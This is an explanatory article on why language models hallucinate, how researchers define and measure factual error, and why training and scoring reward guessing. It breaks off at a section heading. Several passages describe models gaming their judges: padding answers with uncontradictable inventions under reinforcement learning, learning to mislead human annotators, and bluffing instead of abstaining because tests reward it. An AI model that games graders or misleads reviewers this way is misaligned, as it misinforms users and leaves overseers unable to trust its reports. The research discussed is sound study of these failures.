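# Reducing language model hallucination without a formal definition of factual error

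## What hallucination is and why no formal definition exists

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The term "hallucination" is borrowed loosely from psychology, since no false perception is involved. The model gives a wrong date or an invented book title in the same fluent, confident prose it uses for true statements.

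*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using the birthday of its first author, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. On 11 May 2025, the team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model then among the best available, to give the day and month if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers could tell that at least two were wrong, but a user who asked only once would not have seen the contradiction.

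Longer answers often mix true and false claims. When the same researchers asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave the wrong title and year but the correct university, Carnegie Mellon. Somebody has to decide whether that answer counts as one hallucination, two, or a partial one.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. It can learn patterns such as spelling from these examples, but no pattern would let it predict a stranger's birthday.

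Post-training then shapes how the model responds to users. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, a judge gives each one a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The judge may be a person, a second model, or a program that compares the response with a known answer. It has to return a number, so developers cannot train against falsehood directly and instead use a proxy, a measurable test that stands in for it.

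Post-training should turn a system that completes text into one that does not output confident falsehoods, but it only partly succeeds. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the statistics of pretraining and to tests that reward guessing.

### False to the text and false to the world

The word "hallucination" has had more than one meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces it to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Research on summarisation also defined it relative to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) classes a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. The paper calls the hallucination intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the document, for example by recombining the article's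 words to falsely describe a politician as a former mayor of London, and extrinsic when the summary adds material that the document does not contain.

Faithfulness means consistency with the supplied text, and factuality means agreement with the facts. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish the two and warn that the criteria for hallucination differ from task to task. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

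In work on chatbots, "hallucination" now usually has the second sense, a claim that the world contradicts. The older labels are still used, but their meanings have shifted. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the user's prompt. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They use "extrinsic" for answers that contradict the training data or external reality, whereas an extrinsic hallucination as Maynez and colleagues define it may well be true.

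Some researchers prefer to define hallucination without reference to truth. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction in which judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination only requires comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. The advantage is that a judge doesn't have to know what is true. But when a question is asked without a document, the relevant evidence is the training data, and researchers have generally not established that the training data contain the answers to standard test questions.

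### Error, doubt and lying

Hallucinating is also different from lying. A liar says something he believes is false in order to deceive, whereas a model can output a false birthday without having stored the true one. For this reason, some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories patients tell to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) discuss that preference but keep "hallucination" as the general term and restrict it to confident errors. They count a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty, because the reader can see that it needs checking. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, followed a similar rule and marked hedged wrong answers as errors but not hallucinations. Much of the field does not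 make this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues distinguish types of confident error by rewording the question, changing the instructions and varying how randomly the model picks its words, without adding hints. If any version produces the correct answer, the model had access to the knowledge but misapplied it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If no version produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error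 a confabulation, using the term more narrowly than clinicians do.

The labels settle after about ten rephrasings. Another rephrasing can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of correct answers the model cannot produce. However, the procedure requires a known correct answer, so it can only sort errors that someone has already identified.

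### What the formal definitions leave open

A formal definition would have to specify, for any statement in any situation, whether that statement is a hallucination. Mathematical definitions exist, but they are precise because they take that judgment, or the standard used to make it, as given.

"Hallucination is Inevitable", as described in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), defines hallucination inside a "formal world" of computable functions. This definition suits proofs but leaves open how to judge a claim about the actual world. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and prove results that hold however the texts are divided. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that it sidesteps the problem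 of definition. It compares its approach to the theory of image classification, which covers sorting pictures of dogs and cats without deciding how to classify pictures that contain both.

Liu and colleagues make the most direct attempt. Their definition needs four things:

- a set of claims *C*(*y*) extracted from the model's output *y*;
- a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true and may be a document, a database or the state of a web page;
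- a view, meaning the part of that world that the model can observe;
- a conflict policy *P*, which says which source wins when sources disagree.

Together, *W* and *P* determine a truth function *T*. For an input *x* and a claim *c*, *T*(*x*, *c*) is true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*). Suppose an article reports that a company's revenue missed expectations, but a model's summary says it exceeded them. With the article as the reference world, the summary's claim is false, so the summary is a hallucination.

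In chess, the definition leaves little to choose, because the rules and the position determine whether White can capture the queen. Outside such closed worlds, somebody has to choose *W* and *P*, and that choice can determine whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. The definition allows either judgement. Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions have no single complete reference world, and that a practical one will be a bounded and dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

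Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world, and to exclude bluffing that training rewarded. But their formal condition depends only on the claims in the output, so a wrong birthday satisfies it whichever of the two produced it.

### Borderline cases

The open choices matter in quite ordinary situations, though competent judges would not dispute all of them.

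A model whose training text ends in one year may, in the next, name a minister who has since resigned. Judges would agree on whether this is an error if they shared a reference date. Without one, they could easily disagree, because one may grade the answer by what the model could have known and another by what the user needed. Grading against a dated snapshot of the facts resolves the disagreement, but a model that repeats outdated facts from the snapshot then passes.

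Rounding causes less trouble. If a company earned $2.13 billion, few people would object to "$2.1 billion" in conversation, although an accountant preparing a filing would. Liu and colleagues' truth function doesn't specify a tolerance, so a judge has to choose one, and disputes will mostly involve figures near its limit.

Contested claims are harder to label. When historians give different death tolls for a war and a model states one figure without qualification, the figure agrees with some good sources and contradicts others. A conflict policy would produce a label, but Liu and colleagues accept that such policies may be subjective. Competent judges would disagree about these cases even if they had every document.

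The summarisation researcher counts a true but unsupported statement as a hallucination, while the fact-checker does not, because they apply different standards. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) considers such a statement not necessarily an error but still somewhat undesirable, because the reader cannot verify it from the source. In the birthday example, a model that guesses a date at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, but it will have no more basis for that correct answer than for the wrong ones.

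Requested fiction is mostly easy to classify, since nobody thinks a model hallucinates when it invents people for a short story the user asked for. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) allows unsupported additions in creative writing as long as they introduce no false facts about the world. Judges could well disagree about that condition, for example when a historical novel moves a real battle by a year.

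Fiction also exposes a gap in the formal treatment. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and the model's answer includes a population of two million. They class the population claim as unknown because no document establishes whether it is true, so under their definition the made-up figure does not by itself count as a hallucination.

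In the last case, the judge lacks information. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Judges who see only the question and the answer might all agree that the answer is right, even though it misled the user. Kalai and colleagues say that such ambiguities fall outside their definition of error, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

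*FaithBench* (2024), a test built from model-written summaries, had annotators mark passages as consistent with the source, benign, questionable or unwanted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign passages were counted as consistent and questionable ones were kept as a third class. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators worked from verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the responses of 17 models. The two projects used different statistics and tasks, so the size of the gap means little. Some of the higher agreement is also about whether a response matches a known answer, which is easier to agree on than what is true.

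### Specifying a property and targeting it

Specifying a property means giving a rule that decides every case, as the rules of chess do for legal moves. Nobody has specified factual error in this way, but people routinely target it by supplying examples, judges or tests that decide many cases, and then training or selecting models on those verdicts.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical procedure for labeling hallucinations. Three small models each answered 300 questions, giving 900 answers. Annotators first compared each answer with a set of reference answers, and consulted outside sources only when that comparison could not settle a specific claim. One annotator's labels became the standard for the evaluation, and a second annotator's labels served to check reliability. This procedure yields usable hallucination rates without a general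 theory of falsehood: 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 44.7% for Llama-3-8B and 51.0% for Mistral-7B. The rates also depend heavily on the questions, with 72.3% on one of the three question sets and about 30% on each of the others.

The comparison with dogs and cats suggests that this may be good enough, since a classifier can learn from clear pictures and do well on most new ones. But pictures do not change in response to the classifier, whereas under reinforcement learning the model moves towards whatever the judge accepts. Cases that the judge gets wrong, or has no rule for, may therefore become more common as training goes on. For example, a model could learn to make more claims that no reference can contradict, such as a figure for the population of Freedonia.

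Developers' stated aims do not supply a formal definition of factual error either. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is. How far developers can reduce hallucination without a formal definition is therefore a question for experiment. Training on the cases that judges can decide might also reduce falsehoods in the cases they cannot, or it might only teach a model what its judges will accept.

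## Choosing a measurable proxy for factual error

Researchers mainly use five proxies for factual error. They compare the model's answer with a reference answer, split it into claims and check each one, check the whole answer for contradictions with documents, ask people to label it, or have the model answer the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers disagree.

An invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a user asks a model about a chemist called Ilse Brandt and it replies: "Ilse Brandt was born in 1931. She kept bees on the roof of her laboratory. She had a lasting influence on her field." Brandt's encyclopedia entry gives her birth year as 1913. She did keep bees on the roof, but only unpublished family letters mention it. The last sentence is too vague to check.

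### Matching a reference answer

The simplest proxy is whether the model's short answer to a question matches any on a list of acceptable answers that someone wrote in advance. A program checks for a match, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization. Once the list exists, each check takes very little computation.

If the question were "When was Ilse Brandt born?" and the list contained "1913", the program would catch the wrong date. It couldn't check what the biography said about the bees or Brandt's influence. Matching the whole biography against a reference biography wouldn't help, because an accurate answer in different words would also fail.

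Short answers have a milder version of the same problem, because a correct answer may be missing from the list of accepted answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used exact matching to grade an open model, Qwen3-14B, on two sets of factual questions. They then reviewed 150 responses. Of the 62 responses that matching had marked as errors, the reviewer judged 40 correct, 19 wrong and three unclear. The reviewer also confirmed all 64 responses that matching had accepted, so every clear grading mistake in this sample was a correct answer marked as an error.

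The 40 mistakes do not give a general error rate for exact matching. Terven and colleagues chose the sample to cover different combinations of labels and decisions, and one person reviewed labels that ChatGPT had proposed. An earlier audit from the same project, also of 150 responses, found only 11 correct answers that exact matching had rejected.

Many researchers now ask a language model whether an answer means the same as the reference. For example, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o-mini the reference answers, plus known wrong answers where available, and asks it to label each response as correct, hallucinated or abstaining. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. Terven and colleagues tested a judge model on 56 constructed cases that called for judgement, and it labelled 44 (79%) correctly. They had set a minimum of 90%, so they did not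 adopt the judge.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A biography can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore score each fact separately. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in a knowledge source, which in their main experiments is Wikipedia.
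3. A verifier, usually a second language model, reads the passages and judges whether they support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims that the verifier accepts.

For an answer *y* with a list of atomic claims *A*(*y*) and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A*(*y*) that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*(*y*))

A model's FActScore measures factual precision as the average of *f*(*y*) over the answers in which the model did not abstain. Checking claims rather than sentences matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

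The definition rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The Brandt biography meets them less well. People could dispute whether her encyclopedia entry supports "a lasting influence", and the claim about bees counts for as much as her birth year. If we treat each sentence as one claim, the answer would probably score 0 out of 3, even though one of its claims is true.

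FActScore also does not measure how much an answer leaves out. A model that wrote only "Ilse Brandt was a chemist" would score 100%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the procedure for other kinds of long answers. It extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions, advice and fiction. It extracted about 1.9 claims per sentence from answers to history questions, but only 0.03 per sentence from short stories. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a verifier checks the claim against up to ten results.

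VeriScore also penalises answers that contain too little. Let *C* now stand for the number of extracted claims, *S* for the number that the search results support, and *K* for the median number of claims that all the tested models produce on that type of task. Then:

- precision *P* = *S* / *C*
- recall *R* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if no claim has support

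Suppose *K* is 30. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.6. An answer with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.18. Song and colleagues point out that this penalizes a short, direct answer when other models write at length.

For the Brandt biography, VeriScore should skip the sentence about influence and mark the other two claims as unsupported.

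All this checking is slow and expensive. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate that an average answer of 14 sentences requires 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which take about 100 seconds in total. Using commercial models, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. They later trained open models to do this for less. Researchers still use the procedure with newer models, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

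VeriScore also has a definitional problem, since Song and colleagues say they have only a working definition of a verifiable claim. One of their examples is the sentence that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A program could check the victory and the reputation separately, but neither check would establish that the victory solidified the reputation.

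### Searching the whole answer for contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, skip the splitting step. Their verifier takes the user's prompt, the full answer and the eight most relevant passages from a set of web pages, and checks whether anything in the answer contradicts the passages. The answer receives 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

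They designed this test as a reward for reinforcement learning, so it has to be fast. Because the verifier reads everything at once, it processes two to four times as many answers in a given time as a VeriScore reward. To save more time, they downloaded up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance, using an existing answer to the prompt as the search query. If the model later mentions something those pages do not cover, the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

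The Brandt biography receives 0 because 1931 contradicts 1913. If the model corrected the date, the biography would receive 1, since nothing in the documents contradicts its claims about the bees or the lasting influence. The corrected biography would also receive 1 if it said Brandt kept goats on the roof, because the documents don't contradict that either.

### Asking people

Human annotators need instructions, evidence and time, which makes labeling expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour. One group corrected the lists of claims that a language model had extracted from answers, and another checked each claim against Wikipedia. The answers contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and labeling each answer cost about $4. At that price, labeling the 6,500 answers they later scored automatically would have cost about $26,000.

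People given the same evidence usually agree on whether it supports a claim. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators labeled a tenth of the answers and agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 claims against search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.73.

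However, annotators can agree on a false label when they share the same gap in their evidence. Annotators working from the encyclopedia would all find the claim about Brandt's bees unsupported, while a biographer who had read the family letters would accept it. Annotators can also miss evidence that is available to them. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that their annotators had rejected and found three of the labels mistaken, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page. A model trained to win annotators' approval may also learn to mislead them.

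### Measuring disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a proxy that needs no references, documents or labels. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.

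Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest version,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, *H* is about 1.03, and if all ten differ it is about 2.30. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would form three groups, the widest spread possible for three answers.

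High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations", a word Kim and colleagues use differently. The method cannot catch a false claim that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time. It can also flag correct answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998, and the program treated these as different meanings.

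For a biography, the procedure splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer each question three times. Suppose the biography says Brandt was born in 1931, and the new answers are 1928, 1931 and 1935. Together, the four answers have an entropy of 1.04, which is high for a set of that size. If the model mentions bees every time, that claim has an entropy of 0 and passes. The verdict on Brandt's influence depends on whether the program treats "influential" and "widely respected" as having the same meaning.

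Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given a random pair of answers, one wrong and one correct, it ranked the wrong one as riskier about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 69% to 70% for three alternative methods. Semantic entropy therefore helps in choosing which answers to check first, but it would miss many errors. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones.

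In a broader comparison, Li and colleagues ran 16 detection methods, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets that ranged from trivia to computer code. How well a method worked depended on both the task and the model. The reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so the results measure agreement with that model's judgement.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table shows the likely verdicts on the Brandt biography if annotators have only the encyclopedia and the model's repeated answers vary as described above.

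| Proxy | Born in 1931 (false) | Kept bees (true but undocumented) | Lasting influence (vague) | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Wrong | No verdict | No verdict | Wrong on the one question asked |
| FActScore | Not supported | Not supported | Probably not supported | 0 of 3 claims |
| VeriScore | Unsupported | Unsupported | Not extracted | 0 of 2 claims |
| Contradiction search | Contradicted | No contradiction | No contradiction | 0 |
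| Human labels | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Annotators may disagree | One clear error |
| Semantic entropy | Flagged | Passed | Depends on grouping | At least one claim flagged |

All the proxies flag the wrong date, although semantic entropy would have missed it if the model had repeated 1931 every time. They differ most on the claim about bees, because a claim can be unsupported without being contradicted.

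Song and colleagues' human annotators checked 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted nine. For the other 135, the results were inconclusive, nearly always because they did not address some part of the claim. The error rate is 45% if every unsupported claim counts as an error, but about 3% if only contradicted claims count.

Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. For example, even an extensive search found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868.

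The gap is narrower when the source covers its subject well. Among the 30 rejected claims that Min and colleagues re-examined, all from PerplexityAI, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13. Wikipedia should have mentioned another seven if they were true. For example, PerplexityAI credited the actor Julia Faye with a role in *Cleopatra* (1934), but her page and the film's page do not mention each other. Such an omission is good evidence that a claim is false when the source lists someone's films, but weak evidence when a short encyclopedia entry leaves out a chemist's hobby.

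Neither standard matches truth, because requiring support penalises true claims that nobody has documented, and looking only for contradictions lets through any invention that the documents do not cover, such as a population figure for Freedonia. Chen and colleagues reward answers without contradictions during training, but the hallucination rate they report for long answers is the share of claims without support. The evaluation is therefore stricter than the reward, so a model that had learned to fill its answers with undocumented inventions would still score badly.

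### How well automatic verifiers agree with people

Min and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human ones. For each of the three chatbots, at least one version of the automatic procedure came within two percentage points of the human score. For ChatGPT, the best version gave 58.7% and the human annotators gave 58.3%. But that version was almost ten points too low for PerplexityAI, where a different version worked better. So someone evaluating a new model would not know in advance which version to trust.

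A verifier's average score can also be accurate when many of its verdicts on individual claims are wrong. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model based on Llama did, yet its overall scores were often further off. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its scores. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Such cancelling is acceptable for ranking models, but in training each answer receives its own reward, so a mistake on one answer does not make up for a mistake on another.

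Song and colleagues measured agreement with human labels claim by claim. Their best open verifier had an F1 score of 0.841. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a verifier accepts or rejects too many claims. The verifier did best with claims that read like an encyclopedia. The claims it marked as unsupported often connected two facts, or made a judgement about someone's career that no single search result would state.

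Some newer work measures agreement between one program and another. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a single small model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass, which made evaluation 6.6 times faster. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. The two agreed less closely on single claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, the faster model gave the same label to 66%, gave a different label to about 18% and missed 15%. These figures measure how well it imitates VeriScore, including VeriScore's mistakes. Rajendhran also reviewed 401 claims by hand and judged the verification to be mostly accurate, but found missed claims in 29% of the answers.

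### What a detector can learn from examples

A detector might be able to learn the difference between true and false statements from examples, even without a definition of factual error. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove when this is possible for an idealised detector with unlimited computing power.

In this setup, a possible world is the set of statements true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. The list includes the actual world, *K*, but does not identify it. *G* is the set of all statements the language model can output, and the model hallucinates if any of them is not in *K*.

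An adversary shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually show every true statement. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given possible world or to *G*. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only correct examples can succeed only if those examples are also enough to identify the actual world. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied this identification problem decades ago as a question about learning languages. Angluin found the exact condition under which it can be solved, and few collections of worlds meet that condition.

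For example, suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world, every statement is true. In each of the others, only the statements up to some number are true. The model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all statements are true.

The adversary shows statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, every statement would be true, so the detector must eventually guess that the model does not hallucinate. The adversary then repeats statements already shown. If that continued forever, no other statements would be true, so the detector must change its guess. As soon as it does, the adversary returns to new statements. If this cycle repeats forever, every statement eventually appears, so the model does not hallucinate, but the detector never settles on that answer. Correct examples alone don't show whether a missing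 statement is false or has just not appeared yet.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, and claim that detection is impossible there. That appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number, which identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on the illustration.

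In the second version of the problem, the adversary shows every statement, true or false, with a correct label, which makes detection possible for any list of worlds. Whenever a statement labeled false appears, the detector checks whether the model can output it and, if so, reports a hallucination. Any false statement in *G* eventually appears, and if *G* contains none, the detector never reports a hallucination.

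This detector relies on labels instead of a definition of falsehood. Correct text usually cannot replace those labels unless the detector also has some other assumption or signal. In the Brandt example, the encyclopedia is a collection of correct examples, but it exposes the wrong date only because a person has just one birth year. No similar rule connects anything in her entry to the bees. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

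The theorem is a much weaker guide to practice. The theorem's detector can wait until someone labels the relevant statement, but a real detector has to judge unlabeled statements. Farquhar and colleagues found that a detector trained on labeled answers became less accurate when the test questions came from a different dataset. The proof also concerns whether a model hallucinates at all, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is hallucinated. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

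They also assume that every statement is either true or false. If labels replace a definition, somebody still has to decide how to label "a lasting influence on her field", and a detector trained on those labels will learn that person's decisions.

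## Why training and scoring reward guessing

In pretraining, a language model gets only text that people have written, without the labelled errors that a detector needs. Kalai and colleagues argue that it will therefore produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. Post-training could remove many of them by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because most of the tests developers compete on give that response no credit.

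### Why generating is at least as hard as classifying

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could output, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid when that probability is high and rejects it when it is low. If this classifier does badly, the model will also make errors when it writes.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. The classifier then takes a test. Half the texts in the test come from the pretraining data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Their theorem is

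error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model outputs an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model outputs texts that the classifier accepts and how often those texts occur in the language the model is learning.

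The factor of two comes from analyzing the classifier's two kinds of mistake, one of which is accepting a false text. When the classifier does this, the model outputs that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model therefore produces such errors at least twice as often as they appear as mistakes in the test.

Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts. Valid texts make up half the test, so the rejected ones are twice as common in real language as they are in the test. A calibrated model must output rejected texts about as often as they occur in real language. But the model assigns each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output. The rest of the rejected texts it outputs must be errors.

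Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, so its misclassification rate is one half. Since it accepts no dates, δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

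A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If real text always gave the date, such a model would be as miscalibrated as possible, with δ equal to 1, and the theorem's bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models away from always answering this way. If a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction.

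The proof takes *E* as given, so it needs no definition of factual error. The inequality would hold even if *E* were the set of all texts that mention bees, as long as the training data contained no such texts. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the training text contains errors.

The division does affect the size of the bound. The classifier makes few mistakes about spelling, so the theorem predicts few spelling errors, but it predicts many errors about birthdays that are missing from the training data.

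### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already proved a more specific result about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of its examples is a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard makes a good prediction when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model generates whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false.

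The result uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays have not yet appeared. A calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for such people, but it cannot tell their real birthdays from the other 364 dates, so it will be wrong at least about 20% of the time. A model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays it had seen, but it would then give those birthdays too much probability and no longer be calibrated.

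Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions, and training data in which some answers are "I don't know". If *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and *N* is the number of training examples, then for birthdays

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. When *s* is 20% and *N* is a billion, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about *s*, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

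The theorem predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so *s* is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it described. They assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. That assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, and a model could make fewer errors by learning the habit.

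Book and article references fit the theory less well. Most appear in several places, such as publication lists and other papers' citations, so the theorem does not explain why models invent them. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, which would explain why looking them up in a database can help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data. These errors do not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum, but they show that facts seen once are only part of the explanation.

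Kalai and colleagues discuss other causes of hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in "DEEPSEEK" partly because models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models also copy errors from their training data, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, although post-training has reduced some of these.

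According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborated the theory's relationship between hallucination, calibration and the share of facts seen once.

### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong grading

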